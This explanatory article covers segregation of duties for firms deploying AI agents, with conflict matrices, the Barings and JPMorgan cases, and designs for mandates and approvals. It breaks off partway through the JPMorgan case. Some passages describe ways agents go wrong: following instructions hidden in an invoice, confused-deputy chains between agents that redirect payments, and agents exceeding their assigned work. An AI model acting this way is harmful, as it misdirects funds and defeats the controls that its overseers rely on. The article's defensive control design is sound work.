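# Segregation of duties for organizations deploying autonomous AI agents

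## What segregation of duties is and what changes with AI agents

Segregation of duties, or separation of duties, is the practice of dividing a sensitive process among people so that no one person can both take an improper or mistaken action and hide it. Accountants developed it to protect money, and its most familiar form is the cheque that needs two signatures. Banks, government offices and companies now apply it well beyond handling money, including to changes in the software they run on. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, with some freedom to choose the steps. An organization that lets an agent pay invoices or alter a production system is giving it the duties of at least one person, and often of several.

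### Four duties and one payment

Most versions of the rule start from four duties. Authorization means approving a transaction. Custody means holding the asset or carrying out the step that moves it. Recording means entering the transaction in the books. Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same activity, kept by different parties, to find differences.

*Segregation of Duties* (2019), a handbook for local governments from the Office of the Washington State Auditor, divides these duties among four employees. Say a resident pays a $200 water bill in cash. Robert takes the money to the bank and gives the bank's receipt to Angela, who keeps the accounting records and reconciles the bank account. Michael checks that the day's deposit arrived in full and on time. Beth can sign cheques and transfer money between accounts. Robert handles the cash but cannot change the accounting records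 or move funds, and the other three have no access to customers' payments.

Now suppose Robert pockets the $200. The deposit comes up short, and Michael can report the gap without being suspected, since he never had access to the cash. If Robert also had Angela's access to the records, he could hide the theft by reducing the amount the resident appears to owe. The auditor's office calls this a write-off scheme. It describes similar schemes, such as one in which a clerk who can inflate a customer's bill and also opens the mail steals the overpayment.

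When the duties are separated, Robert needs an accomplice, who may refuse or tell someone. The University of Edinburgh's *Segregation of Duties*, a finance-office guide, calls the rule a deterrent for this reason. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, sets the internal-control rules for federal agencies. Its *Federal Internal Control Standards* acknowledge that segregation still cannot fully stop managers from overriding controls, because two or more employees can act together.

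Segregation of duties also helps catch honest mistakes, because a second person checks the work. If one payment in a hundred is wrong and the checker misses one wrong payment in ten, one payment in a thousand goes out wrong. This calculation holds only if the checker's mistakes are independent of the maker's. A checker who relies on the same faulty supplier list as the maker will miss most of the errors the list causes.

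There is no agreed number of duties to separate. GAO lists three, which are authority, custody and accounting. The University of Edinburgh treats accounting and reconciling as one function and adds procurement. In the Washington example, Angela both adjusts the records and reconciles the bank account, which a stricter scheme would split. Under all of these schemes, whoever can move the asset should not also control the record of where it went.

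Many offices are too small to separate duties. The Office of the Washington State Auditor wrote its handbook with governments of fewer than 20 or even 10 employees in mind, and it recommends compensating controls, which are checks that an organization adds where it cannot separate duties, such as a later review by an outsider. A town might ask an elected official to review its bank statements, or swap reviews with a neighbouring town. According to the handbook, these controls can reduce the risk to an acceptable level even where they can't remove it.

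### How banks and trading firms apply it

Banks usually apply the rule as maker-checker, also called the four-eyes principle, under which whoever prepares a transaction cannot approve it. A bank can bar a clerk from ever holding both roles, or it can apply the rule to each transaction, so that the same clerk may prepare some vouchers and issue cheques for others, but never issue a cheque for a voucher he or she prepared. Computer scientists call the second, looser version dynamic separation of duties. It gives a small team more flexibility, but the system has to record who did what to each item.

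Trading firms separate whole departments. Traders in the front office make the deals. The middle office measures the resulting risk, checks it against limits and tests whether the traders' valuations are reasonable. The back office confirms each deal with the other party, settles the money and keeps the records. A trader who also ran the back office could enter false trades or bury losses, as happened at Barings, the British bank that collapsed in 1995.

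The Basel Committee, through which central banks and bank supervisors agree on common standards, set out the general principle three years later in its *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998). Principle 6 calls on banks to segregate duties appropriately and avoid giving staff conflicting responsibilities. Banks should identify areas where conflicts of interest could arise, keep them to a minimum and have someone independent monitor them carefully.

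Besides traders who run their own back office, the Basel Committee warned against letting one person approve a payment and make it, handle both customers' accounts and the bank's own, or assess a borrower's loan documents and then monitor the borrower. It also called for periodic reviews of key individuals' responsibilities to ensure that none of them can conceal improper actions. The framework covers all of a bank's activities, and exactly how it applies depends on the nature, complexity and risks of the business. The Committee still lists it as current. The principle concerns personnel, so an organization that wants to apply it to software has to make that extension itself.

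Banks add a broader division, the three lines of defence, which the Basel Committee's *Revisions to the principles for the sound management of operational risk* (2021) also uses. The people who run a business form the first line and own its risks. A separate risk function forms the second line and oversees them. Internal audit, the third line, tests whether both are doing their work. Maker-checker is a separate control. A payments clerk and the supervisor who approves the clerk's payments both sit in the first line, so a firm can apply maker-checker perfectly and still have no independent oversight. A firm with a large risk department and a busy audit team may also let one clerk prepare and release the same payment.

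### The agent and the people around it

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a law review article, contrasts "copilots", language models that produce content on request, with "autopilots", agents that plan a task and then act on it through other software. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and acts within an environment. It distinguishes agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, from autonomy, the extent to which the designers let the agent run without involving its user. Agency grows with the tools an agent can use. An agent that runs all day without supervision but has only a calculator has low agency and high autonomy, while one that can browse, write and execute code but must ask before continuing has high agency and low autonomy.

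Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make independently of an agent's capabilities. They grade autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An agent's tools determine which of the four duties it can perform, and its autonomy determines whether a person is involved between one duty and the next. A company can therefore reduce a conflict by removing a tool or by requiring a person's involvement between duties.

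The owner of an agent that pays suppliers' invoices might be the head of accounts payable, whose business purpose it serves and who answers for its results. A builder writes its instructions and connects it to the company's systems. An approver decides whether to release a new version or allow an unusually large payment. A monitor watches the agent's activity, follows up alerts and can stop it. An auditor later tests whether the others did their jobs. In a small firm, one engineer may be the builder, approver and monitor, which is the same small-office problem the Washington auditor has.

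An agent's mandate is the written statement of what it may do, with which systems and within what limits. A credential is the key, token or account that lets a person or an agent act in a system. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026), a control design for financial agents, assigns each mandate a named human owner, an approving body and a date for the next review. The agent must submit a structured statement of the action it proposes rather than call a payment tool directly. A separate control then checks the statement against rules and records the decision.

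### How an agent differs from an employee

Speed is the most obvious difference. The Illinois State Board of Education's *Separation of Duties for Purchasing* describes a slow process in which several people handle a school's purchase. Someone checks that the invoice matches the purchase order and forwards it. The fiscal officer or superintendent compares the invoice, the order and the receiving report, and approves payment. A bookkeeper enters the purchase in the ledger. The school board or an external auditor reviews the whole process afterwards. An agent with access to the purchasing, payment and ledger systems could do everything before that final review in seconds.

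Human organizations separate some duties without planning to, because no one has the time or training to do every job and paper sits on desks where other people see it. Software removes that protection, so an agent's preparing a payment and releasing it are separated only if someone designs the process that way. GAO already applies segregation of duties to information technology, to keep individuals from "controlling all critical stages of a process" or overriding automated ones. An agent can come to control all of those stages without anyone deciding that it should, because each department connected it to one more system.

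The speed of AI agents also makes it harder for a second person to check their work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organizations, states that oversight depends on whether the reviewer can understand an agent's decisions and keep up with their pace and volume. If an agent prepares 1,000 payments in an hour and a person spends one minute on each, the review takes nearly 17 hours. Adding agents makes both understanding and keeping up harder, because the reviewer also has to follow the messages the agents send one another.

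The Office of the Washington State Auditor advises matching each employee's software access to the job, "no more, no less". That is feasible when one employee has one login, but an agent may act through a service account in the purchasing system, a token at the bank and a third identity in the ledger. Software that checks each account separately for conflicting duties will find one duty per account and flag nothing. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* addresses part of this problem. A key shows which credential acted, but a registered agent identity is needed to show the agent's purpose, its permitted areas and the duties it must stay separate from. PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* recommends assessing segregation over the full chain of a transaction, including the combined actions of several agents. PwC sells such advice, but the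 recommendation is sound because a conflict that spans three systems can't be detected by checking any one of them alone.

An agent can also run in many copies, which is a more serious problem for maker-checker because the rule is based on the number of people involved. If one copy prepares a payment and another approves it, the log shows two identities, so the transaction formally complies. But both copies have the same underlying model and perhaps the same instructions, so if one misreads something, the other is likely to misread it too. The one-in-a-thousand calculation above fails here for the same reason it fails with the shared supplier list.

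Some agents can also create other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends limiting a new instance's authority, generally to a subset of its parent's permissions. This keeps authority from growing but does not separate duties. A parent that may prepare and approve payments can let one child prepare them and another approve them. Each child then has less authority than the parent, but the parent still directs both sides of the transaction.

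Designers can build stronger splits into the software. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that extend and improve themselves, an agent can grant permissions to its children but never to itself. The system also supports having one agent build a program and another run it. The builder cannot run the program, and the runner receives it under a digest, a short code computed from its exact contents, and cannot change it. This applies the logic of maker-checker to files and ensures that the program that runs is the one that was built. The ban on self-granted permissions applies to every agent in the system, but the builder-and-runner split is optional.

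The same concern applies to recording. Companies often rely on an agent's own log to find out what it did, which is like having Robert keep the ledger. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) starts from the premise that the agents under observation should not have sole control of the evidence about them. It describes a hypothetical company of agents under a "CEO agent", with one executive agent responsible for operations and another for evidence. Both executives report to the CEO agent, so the separation ends at that level unless people outside the hierarchy also hold some of the evidence. The model also calls for separation in the surrounding human governance.

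Penalties are the last difference, and perhaps the hardest to design around. An employee who considers helping Robert risks losing a job and a reputation, and possibly going to prison, but an agent has no wages to lose. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual remedies for an unfaithful representative, might not work on agents whose decisions people cannot interpret and which operate at great speed and scale. This argument is legal and economic theory and has not been tested by experiment. It does seem right, though, that the part of segregation that relies on fear of being caught won't work on the agent itself. Much of the standard advice on spotting trouble doesn't apply either. The Office of the Washington State Auditor tells managers to notice changes in an employee's lifestyle, financial pressures and odd working hours, and an agent shows none of these.

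### Does a rule against dishonest staff fit software?

Someone could fairly object that segregation of duties is the wrong control for AI agents. It was developed to stop embezzlers, and software has no financial motive to steal. Companies have let ordinary accounting programs calculate, post and pay for decades without using a second program to check the first. GAO considers automated controls generally more reliable than manual ones because human error affects them less. On this view, a company should test its agent thoroughly, restrict its access and skip the bureaucracy of segregating duties.

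AI agents are harder to test than ordinary accounting software. A conventional payment program follows fixed rules, so a test is good evidence of how it will behave later. An agent chooses its steps and may handle an unfamiliar invoice in a way that no tester tried. Segregation of duties guards against mistakes as well as theft. The University of Edinburgh gives errors and fraud equal weight, and the Washington handbook does much the same. An agent can hide a mistake without intending to, for example by paying the wrong supplier and then marking its own payment as matched.

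The agent's owner still has a budget and a target, the builder wants to ship the new version, and the approver wants to clear the queue. Some of them will occasionally be dishonest. Before the agent arrived, a dishonest employee in accounts payable needed help from someone in another department to commit fraud. If the agent can add a supplier, approve an invoice and release the money, a dishonest builder can do it alone by changing the agent's instructions, because the agent combines duties that the company had kept separate. An outsider who misleads the agent, for instance with instructions hidden in the text of an invoice, can use the same combination of duties.

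The objection doesn't justify dropping the rule, but it is right that deterrence won't carry over, because it works on people and not on agents. Two agents can also let the same bad payment through without colluding. The objection also has some merit for narrow tasks, such as only sorting incoming invoices into folders, where a second approver costs money and adds very little protection.

Agents could even improve segregation of duties in some cases. A two-person town office with too few staff to separate its duties might use an agent as the independent reviewer it could not afford, comparing every deposit with the bank's record each night. Whether that agent would be independent depends on who wrote its instructions and who can change them. If the clerk who handles the cash controls those instructions, the duties are still not separated.

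## Deciding which duties must be held by different people

### Barings

On 26 February 1995, administrators took over the parent company of the Barings Group, which had been in merchant banking for more than 230 years. Nick Leeson, the general manager of the subsidiary Barings Futures Singapore, had lost more than twice the group's capital in unauthorized trades. The Board of Banking Supervision's official *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) attributed the collapse to failed controls and confused management rather than the complexity of the trades.

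Barings had authorized Leeson to profit from price differences between the Singapore and Osaka futures exchanges. Managers saw little risk in this because it involved no outright bets on where prices would go. But according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), which summarizes the inquiry, Leeson spent two and a half years making such bets on Japanese shares and government bonds. He also controlled the back office, so he could alter the details of his trades and move the losses into secret accounts.

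The loss grew slowly at first. It was more than £20 million at the end of 1993, according to a statement to Parliament by Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (Hansard, 1995). By the end of 1994 it was over £200 million, while Barings' draft accounts for the year showed a profit of £102 million. It reached £827 million by 27 February 1995, and £927 million after the costs of closing out every position. The group had about £350 million of capital at the end of 1994, so it might have survived if someone had found the loss then.

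Nobody was clearly responsible for finding it. Leeson reported through several lines of management, and Clarke told Parliament that no one at Barings accepted responsibility for his activities throughout 1994. Managers in London kept sending money without independently checking Singapore's requests or trying to reconcile them with any known trading position. They generally believed they were lending to clients, but they had apparently lent more than £300 million against about £31 million of clients' collateral. Clarke said that the information behind the requests was meaningless and that managers would have discovered this if they had examined it. A check in London could therefore have caught Leeson without any change in Singapore.

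Barings also had a warning in August 1994, when its internal auditors recommended that Leeson give up the back office, but management did not act. *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank* (Gleeson and Eisenhammer, 1995) describes the months that followed, drawing on leaked documents from the administrators' investigators. Managers held meetings and commissioned reports, while Leeson avoided the executives who wanted explanations. The head of the Singapore office did not accept that someone else should take over settlements until early February 1995, about three weeks before the collapse. The amount that Barings could not reconcile grew from £22 million at the end of 1993 to £306 million on 24 February 1995.

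Leeson declined to help the inquiry, which could not establish his motives or whether he acted alone. Those gaps matter little for understanding the controls, because the inquiry could establish without him what Barings' managers had failed to check.

### Eleven duties and their conflicts

The duties involved in running an agent are harder to see on an organization chart than Leeson's two jobs were, because several of them are settings in software. There are at least eleven. Someone defines the agent's mandate, someone builds the agent, someone grants its credentials and someone approves its release. Once it is running, someone approves its more important actions, the agent executes them, and a person or a system records them. Someone reconciles that record with an outside one, such as a bank statement. Someone monitors the agent, someone can stop it, and someone investigates when a payment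 or a system change goes wrong.

Eleven duties make 55 pairs. A pair conflicts if one dishonest or careless person holding both duties could do harm and keep everyone else from noticing. Two shortcuts make the pairs quicker to check. Anyone who can change an agent's instructions unchecked effectively holds the agent's duties too, so building conflicts with nearly everything that executing conflicts with. Anyone who can grant credentials can acquire almost any other duty by creating a login for it.

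| One person holds | Harm the person could do | Why nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Define the mandate, grant credentials | Widen the agent's limits and open up access to match | A reviewer who compares the mandate with the access finds no difference |
| Define the mandate, approve release | Put an agent into service with limits that suit the owner's own targets | The approval refers back to the owner's limits |
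| Build, grant credentials | Connect the agent to the bank through a spare account | Nobody else knows that the account belongs to the agent |
| Build, approve release | Add an instruction that favours one supplier | The release has a proper approval on file |
| Build, approve actions | Make the agent propose false payments and accept them | Every payment has an approval |
| Build, execute | Run an unapproved version with live credentials | The approved version is back in place before anyone looks |
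| Build, record or reconcile | Make the agent pay the wrong account | The same person enters the payment as correct or marks it as matched |
| Build or execute, monitor | Let a faulty or rigged version run | The same person dismisses the alerts as false alarms |
| Grant credentials, approve or execute actions | Create a second identity and play both sides of a payment | The log shows two users |
| Grant credentials, record or reconcile | Create an account, use it and delete it | The same person edits the log or explains away the gap |
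| Approve actions, execute | Pay an invented invoice | The paperwork is complete |
| Approve actions, record or reconcile | Approve a payment to a friend's company | The same person writes the explanation at month end |
| Execute, record | Pay one account and enter another | The ledger shows the right supplier |
| Execute, reconcile | Send money to the wrong place, by fraud or by mistake | The same person marks the payment as matched |
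| Record, reconcile | Cover up a loss that someone else caused | The same person adjusts the entries until the books agree with the bank |
| Investigate, any other duty | Leave one's own part out of the findings | Nobody else examines the evidence |

Some duties should be held by the same person. Whoever monitors the agent should also be able to stop it, because otherwise the agent keeps making payments while the monitor looks for a colleague with the authority.

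Published role matrices tend to be shorter. *Control 2.8*, part of an unofficial framework for financial firms that build agents on Microsoft's tools, separates developers, reviewers, approvers, release managers and platform administrators. It requires more separation as the risk increases. A personal agent needs none, an agent that a team shares needs an approver other than its creator, and an agent for the whole enterprise needs four different people to create, review, approve and deploy it. That is a sensible way to use limited staff. But the matrix covers only getting an agent into service and configuring the platform. It omits approving, recording and reconciling payments, which were the duties that mattered at Barings.

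The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the general requirement for separating duties in control AC-5 of its catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). An organization must identify and document the duties that need separation, and define access to its systems to support that separation. NIST lets each organization decide which duties to list, but its guidance names one conflict. Staff who administer access should not also administer audit functions. Because violations can span several systems, the guidance also advises organizations to consider all their systems together when writing the policy.

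AC-5 refers to the duties of "individuals" and, unlike the next control in the catalogue, on least privilege, does not explicitly cover software processes that act for users. An organization could therefore comply with the wording of AC-5 while leaving its agents out of the list. NIST is working on versions of the catalogue for single agents and for groups of agents in its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* ("super intelligence" is the term that US agencies must now use for AI). In October 2026 the project listed a concept paper and a draft outline for predictive AI, but no finished overlay for agents. Until one exists, it is safer to read AC-5 as treating an agent's duties as duties of the people who control it.

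### Never the same person, or never on the same payment

Dynamic separation applies the separation rule to each transaction. Static separation is stricter because a person who holds one of two conflicting roles can never hold the other.

The best-known formal model of the static kind is the Clark-Wilson model, published in 1987 by David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. They argued that businesses worry less than armies do about keeping data secret and more about keeping it correct. In their model, users can change important data only by running certified procedures, each of which takes the data from one valid state to another. A list sets out which user may run which procedure on which data, and someone has to certify that the list keeps conflicting duties apart. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop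 on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records that computer scientists and auditors met that October to respond to the paper.

The model suits agents well. The payment tool is the certified procedure and the agent is one of its users, so the agent can propose a payment but can't write to the ledger. The engineer who certifies the tool may not run it on live accounts.

Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, showed how computers can enforce dynamic separation. He disagreed with Clark and Wilson, who thought that computers would struggle to enforce it and wanted it to be at most an optional feature of security standards. In his method, each voucher carries its own history, as a paper form does. A cheque voucher starts with three blanks, for the clerk who prepares it, the supervisor who approves it, and the clerk who issues the cheque. When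 Tom prepares the voucher, the system writes his name in the first blank, and when Dick approves it, the system writes his name in the second. If Tom then tries to issue the cheque, the system finds his name on the voucher and refuses, but Harry, another clerk, can issue it.

Sandhu's scheme can also apply rules across records. If Dick created an account, the system can stop him from approving cheques drawn on it. The scheme also lets a supervisor stand in for an absent clerk, as long as the supervisor doesn't then approve the same voucher. Sandhu thought this flexibility essential, because staff will work around a control they find too rigid. The scheme also lets a supervisor who has prepared a voucher, and finds no other supervisor free to approve it, ask a clerk to take over responsibility for the preparation without redoing it. This looks riskier, because unless the clerk checks the work,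 only one person has looked at the voucher even though it carries two names.

Nash and Poland, two British security consultants, gave an example of a dynamic policy from real commerce that could run efficiently. They also described a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that separated duties sensibly but did not meet the Clark-Wilson rules. An organization should use the Clark-Wilson model as a design guide, not as a test that every good system will pass.

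Dynamic separation needs an extra rule for agents because two copies of one agent don't check each other independently. All copies of an agent, and all agents that the same person can change, must count as one party to a transaction.

Sandhu also considered what happens when a program takes over the approval. Some people argued that one program could then prepare, approve and issue the cheque, provided that its programmer did not run it in production. Sandhu wanted to keep three programs so that no single programmer could modify all of them. Duties are then separated among the people who write, maintain and install the software, rather than among the people who carry out the steps. Three agents maintained by a single engineer do not meet this requirement, however carefully the firm restricts each agent's permissions.

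### When agents pass work to each other

A company can apply all of this to each agent and still miss a conflict between agents. Suppose one agent maintains supplier records, another pays invoices, and neither has the other's permissions. A payment fails because the supplier's account has closed. The payment agent requests the new account number, the records agent updates the file with one from a recent email sent by a fraudster, and the payment agent tries again. Every permission check passes, but together the two agents have changed a supplier's bank details and sent money to the new account, which no single employee should be able to do.

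*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this kind of failure a "confused deputy", in which an agent that lacks a permission acts through another agent that has it. The framework recommends a new authorization for each sensitive action. That would help here only if the check traced the request back to a person entitled to make it, because the records agent would pass a check of its own permission to edit records.

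Agents can also combine judgement calls that are each within their authority into a decision that none of them had the authority to make. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives an example from insurance underwriting, where any account with three or more material exceptions must be escalated. Several steps each settle one doubtful point in a reasonable way, and each time this removes an exception. The account reaches the escalation step with fewer than three exceptions and is not escalated. An invoice could be wrongly approved in the same way if one agent treats a price difference as rounding and another treats a misspelled company name as a typing error.

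Approving every step does not amount to approving the whole. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) prove in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that some violations cannot be detected by any monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. Most conflicts of duty are easier to detect because they leave a trail within a single transaction. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) distinguishes local violations, such as a transfer to a banned recipient, from cumulative ones, which show up only in relation to earlier events. Its method tracks where each item came from and returns a verdict of "allowed", "violation" or, when the history is incomplete, "unknown". This is close to Sandhu's voucher, and the third verdict is a useful addition because a system that can't tell who changed the bank details has no basis for letting the payment through.

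A conflict matrix may also list separations that software does not enforce. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) distinguishes what the platform lets an agent do from the work that the organization assigned to it. Organizations enforce that assignment through process, review and convention, not through software. The paper is about agents that go beyond their assigned work but stay within their permissions, even though nobody has attacked them or told them to interfere. An organization should therefore fill in its matrix from the agents' actual permissions, not from their job descriptions. *Control 2.8* adds that automated identities may not belong to the user groups through which an organization checks its staff's roles, so a check could find no conflicts among employees without ever testing the agents.

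*AuthorityLens* (2026) measures the authority that a set-up of agents has when all its controls and routes are combined. A firm can do a rough version by hand by listing every route by which money can leave and counting how many independent people must cooperate on each one. The lowest count is the firm's real degree of separation. Suppose the normal payment route takes two people, but the agent can also issue refunds through the sales system on its own. The lowest count is then one if someone has to approve changes to the agent, and zero if no one does. Adding a reviewer to the payment route would not raise it.

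### An invoice agent in a large firm

One example is an agent that pays supplier invoices. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) outlines a similar agent for small and medium-sized companies. It extracts the data from each invoice, compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received, flags mismatches and prepares a proposal for approval. It cannot change supplier data or release a payment above a set threshold. In the example used here, a person approves every payment, though a real firm would probably allow small payments without approval.

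The approval requirement has to be enforced outside the agent. *CAGE-1* (2026), a scheme for evaluating companies' agents, gives the example of a $75,000 supplier payment whose requester may create payments but may not approve one that large. The agent's tools can prepare the payment, but no instruction goes to the bank until the payment is approved.

Maintaining supplier data should have its own row in the matrix, as a twelfth duty. Someone who can change a supplier's bank details can divert the payment for a genuine invoice without having to forge one.

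In the matrix below, "never" means nobody may hold both duties. "Per item" means nobody may perform both for the same supplier, version or payment. "Yes" means one person may hold both.

| | Supplier details | Change agent | Grant access | Approve version | Approve payment | Pay | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change agent | Never | | | | | | |
| Grant access | Never | Never | | | | | |
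| Approve version | Yes | Per item | Yes | | | | |
| Approve payment | Per item | Never | Never | Yes | | | |
| Pay | Never | Never | Never | Yes | Never | | |
| Record | Yes | Never | Never | Yes | Per item | Never | |
| Reconcile | Never | Never | Never | Yes | Per item | Never | Never |

Paying and approving a payment would often be "per item" for human clerks, but the entry here is "never" because the agent makes the payments. An agent that approves alternate invoices provides no real second check. Two engineers can approve each other's versions, so that entry is "per item". Whether a second AI system could act as the approver is a separate question, which depends on how independent its mistakes are of the first agent's.

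A large firm can fill every role with a different person. The next table compares this arrangement with that of a firm that has three people available.

| Duty | Large firm | Three people |
|---|---|---|
| Define the mandate | Head of accounts payable | Director |
| Build and change the agent | Automation engineer | Operations manager |
| Grant credentials | Access administrator | Director, with the bookkeeper's consent |
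| Approve a version | Finance systems manager | Director |
| Maintain supplier details | Supplier data clerk | Bookkeeper enters, director confirms |
| Approve payments | Payments supervisor | Director |
| Pay | Invoice agent | Invoice agent |
| Record | Ledger accountant | Bookkeeper |
| Reconcile | Treasury analyst | Bookkeeper |
| Monitor | Operational risk analyst | Bookkeeper |
| Stop | Analyst, supervisor or engineer | Any of the three |
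| Investigate | Investigator from outside finance and engineering | Outside accountant |

Large firms can get this wrong in a different way, by grouping duties by subject. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026), a design for running a company's processes with many agents, lists invoice validation, payment proposals, payment execution and supplier reconciliation under one accounts payable manager. This grouping does no harm if different people control the agents behind those functions, but a manager or engineer who can change all four can get a false invoice validated, paid and matched. For this reason, the treasury analyst in the table sits outside accounts payable and works from a statement sent directly by the bank.

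### The same agent with three people

A firm with three people can't keep every separation. The best ones to give up are those whose loss wouldn't let one person both move money and hide it. The bookkeeper in the table both records and reconciles payments, which is not allowed under the matrix. But the bookkeeper can't approve a payment, change the agent or send money, and so could cover up a theft but not commit one alone. The director defines the mandate and also approves the agent's versions, so the firm loses a second opinion on the agent's limits, which is a real but tolerable loss.

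A firm that has to combine duties should leave reconciliation separate for as long as possible from any duty that can move money, including paying, changing the agent and granting access. Someone who held both would have the same combination of duties Leeson had. Approving and paying should be the second-to-last pair to combine. If one person could do both, the firm would lose its chance to prevent a bad payment, but an independent reconciliation would still reveal it afterwards.

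The firm can test this arrangement by considering how each of the three people might steal. If the operations manager rigs the agent to pay an invoice twice, the director has to approve the new version and then the second payment. If the director misses the problem both times, the bookkeeper finds two payments for one delivery on the bank statement. If the bookkeeper changes a supplier's account number, the director discovers it, because the director confirms every change by phoning the supplier on a number already on file. If the director approves an invented invoice from a friend's company, the bookkeeper notices that nothing arrived. This last check is the weakest because the bookkeeper works for the director, so the bookkeeper needs someone outside the firm to tell.

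Wherever one person holds two duties that should be separate, a compensating control is added. The bookkeeper both records and reconciles transactions, so the outside accountant repeats the reconciliation using statements sent directly by the bank, not copies forwarded by the bookkeeper. The director both grants access and approves payments, so the bank requires the bookkeeper's consent before it adds or changes a user, and sends the accountant a list of everyone who can make payments. The director also sets both the agent's permissions and its mandate, so the accountant compares the two every quarter. If an outside vendor built the agent and can update it remotely, the vendor's staff hold the duty of changing it, and their updates also need the director's approval.

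Most of these controls find problems late, and the firm can calculate how much money an agent could pay out before a check. If the agent pays ten invoices a day averaging £800, a monthly check leaves £160,000 exposed over 20 working days, while a weekly check leaves £40,000. The Washington auditor's advice on compensating controls was for small offices where clerks set the pace of work. A firm that uses an agent to make payments faster should check them more often or cap what the agent can pay between checks.

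Small firms most often break their own rules when someone is on holiday, and dynamic separation helps here. If the director is away, payments can wait, or the bookkeeper can approve urgent ones to existing suppliers while the supplier list stays frozen. The director then reconciles those payments after returning, so that nobody reconciles a payment they approved. If the bookkeeper is away, the outside accountant does the reconciliation. If the operations manager is away, nobody changes the agent, but either of the others can still stop it.

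## Setting the agent's limits and approving releases

The invoice agent's mandate should set the largest payment the agent may propose, how many payments it may propose in a day, and what it should do with an invoice that matches no order. The conflict matrix only covers who may hold which duty. The firm also has to make sure it runs the version of the agent it approved, since a limit that suited one version may be wrong for the next.

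### What a mandate contains

The table shows a mandate for the large firm's invoice agent. The amounts are only illustrations.

| Part | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay suppliers' invoices correctly and on time |
| Permitted actions | Read invoices, match them with orders and receipts, propose payments, send approved payments |
| Permitted systems | Purchasing system (reading only), payment queue, one bank account |
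| Money limits | £10,000 per payment, £25,000 per supplier per week, £60,000 per day |
| Volume limit | 100 payments a day |
| Time limits | Working hours only; the mandate lapses after six months |
| Forbidden actions | Changing supplier details, creating other agents, changing its own instructions |
| Referral to a person | No matching order, bank details changed in the past 30 days, price more than 2% above the order |

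One money limit is rarely enough. With only a limit on each payment, the agent could pay a false £90,000 invoice in ten payments of £9,000. The weekly limit per supplier stops that, and the daily limit caps the damage from errors spread over many suppliers. If payments are reconciled every five working days, the daily limit also caps the exposure between checks at £300,000. The limits should also count payments the agent has sent but the bank has not yet settled.

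The volume limit keeps the queue small enough for one payments supervisor to review properly. At two minutes per payment, reviewing a full day's queue already takes three hours and twenty minutes.

A list of forbidden actions gives the tester specific things to try, even though the agent already shouldn't do anything the mandate doesn't permit. The list also helps when a builder later connects a broad tool, such as general access to a database, that would also let the agent edit supplier records.

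For each permitted action, the mandate should record whether the firm can undo it. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) grade what agents can affect on five levels. The top two levels distinguish changes that are easy to reverse, such as a draft or a pending record, from those that are hard to reverse, such as a payment. They point out that reversibility depends on the action and not on who authorized it, so a bank transfer is no easier to recover if a supervisor approved it.

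Safin and Balta also distinguish two ways to involve a person. A checkpoint is a pause at a fixed step, whatever the agent has produced. Escalation is a pause that the agent starts, for example because the documents contradict each other or its confidence is low. Escalation saves people's time, but it fails when the agent is confidently wrong. An agent that misreads £1,000 as £10,000 has no reason to escalate. The referral conditions in the table are therefore facts that the payment system can test without relying on the agent's judgement. The agent may also refer other cases.

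### Who drafts it, who sets the limits and who signs

The agent's owner should draft the agent's purpose and permitted actions, because the owner knows the work. In the large firm, the owner is the head of accounts payable. The automation engineer who builds the agent can advise on which limits the software can enforce. The risk function should set the limits based on the loss the firm can bear, because an owner with a backlog will tend to base them on the number of invoices waiting. The owner and the head of risk then sign the document, and the access administrator grants no credentials beyond what it permits.

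The three-person firm has no risk function. Its director can draft the mandate, the outside accountant can propose the limits, and the bank can enforce a daily cap that it won't raise without the bookkeeper's consent.

The owner should not choose the measure the firm uses to judge the agent. Suppose the head of accounts payable picks the share of invoices paid without human help. Every referral then lowers the agent's score, even one that catches fraud, and the easiest way to raise the score is to loosen the conditions for referral. Even an honest owner will do this if they think the conditions are too strict.

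Owners know things that a risk analyst doesn't, such as which suppliers always round their prices, so they should be free to propose measures. But someone else should choose which measures to use and calculate the results from records the owners can't edit.

### JPMorgan's new risk model

Managers at Barings barely checked Leeson. JPMorgan Chase had many limits, which its staff measured daily, but in 2012 it lost at least $6.2 billion in its Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested the bank's surplus deposits. Traders in London had built an enormous position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts.

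One of the limits was on value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day. The bank used a 95% confidence level, so losses should exceed the estimate on about one trading day in 20. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the CIO's trades pushed the whole bank over its $125 million VaR limit for four days in a row in January 2012. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and the bank's chief risk officer agreed to a temporary limit of $140 million. Staff expected a new VaR model for the CIO to solve the problem.

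The CIO began using the model at the end of January, and the CIO's reported VaR fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not reduced their positions. The face value of the portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March.

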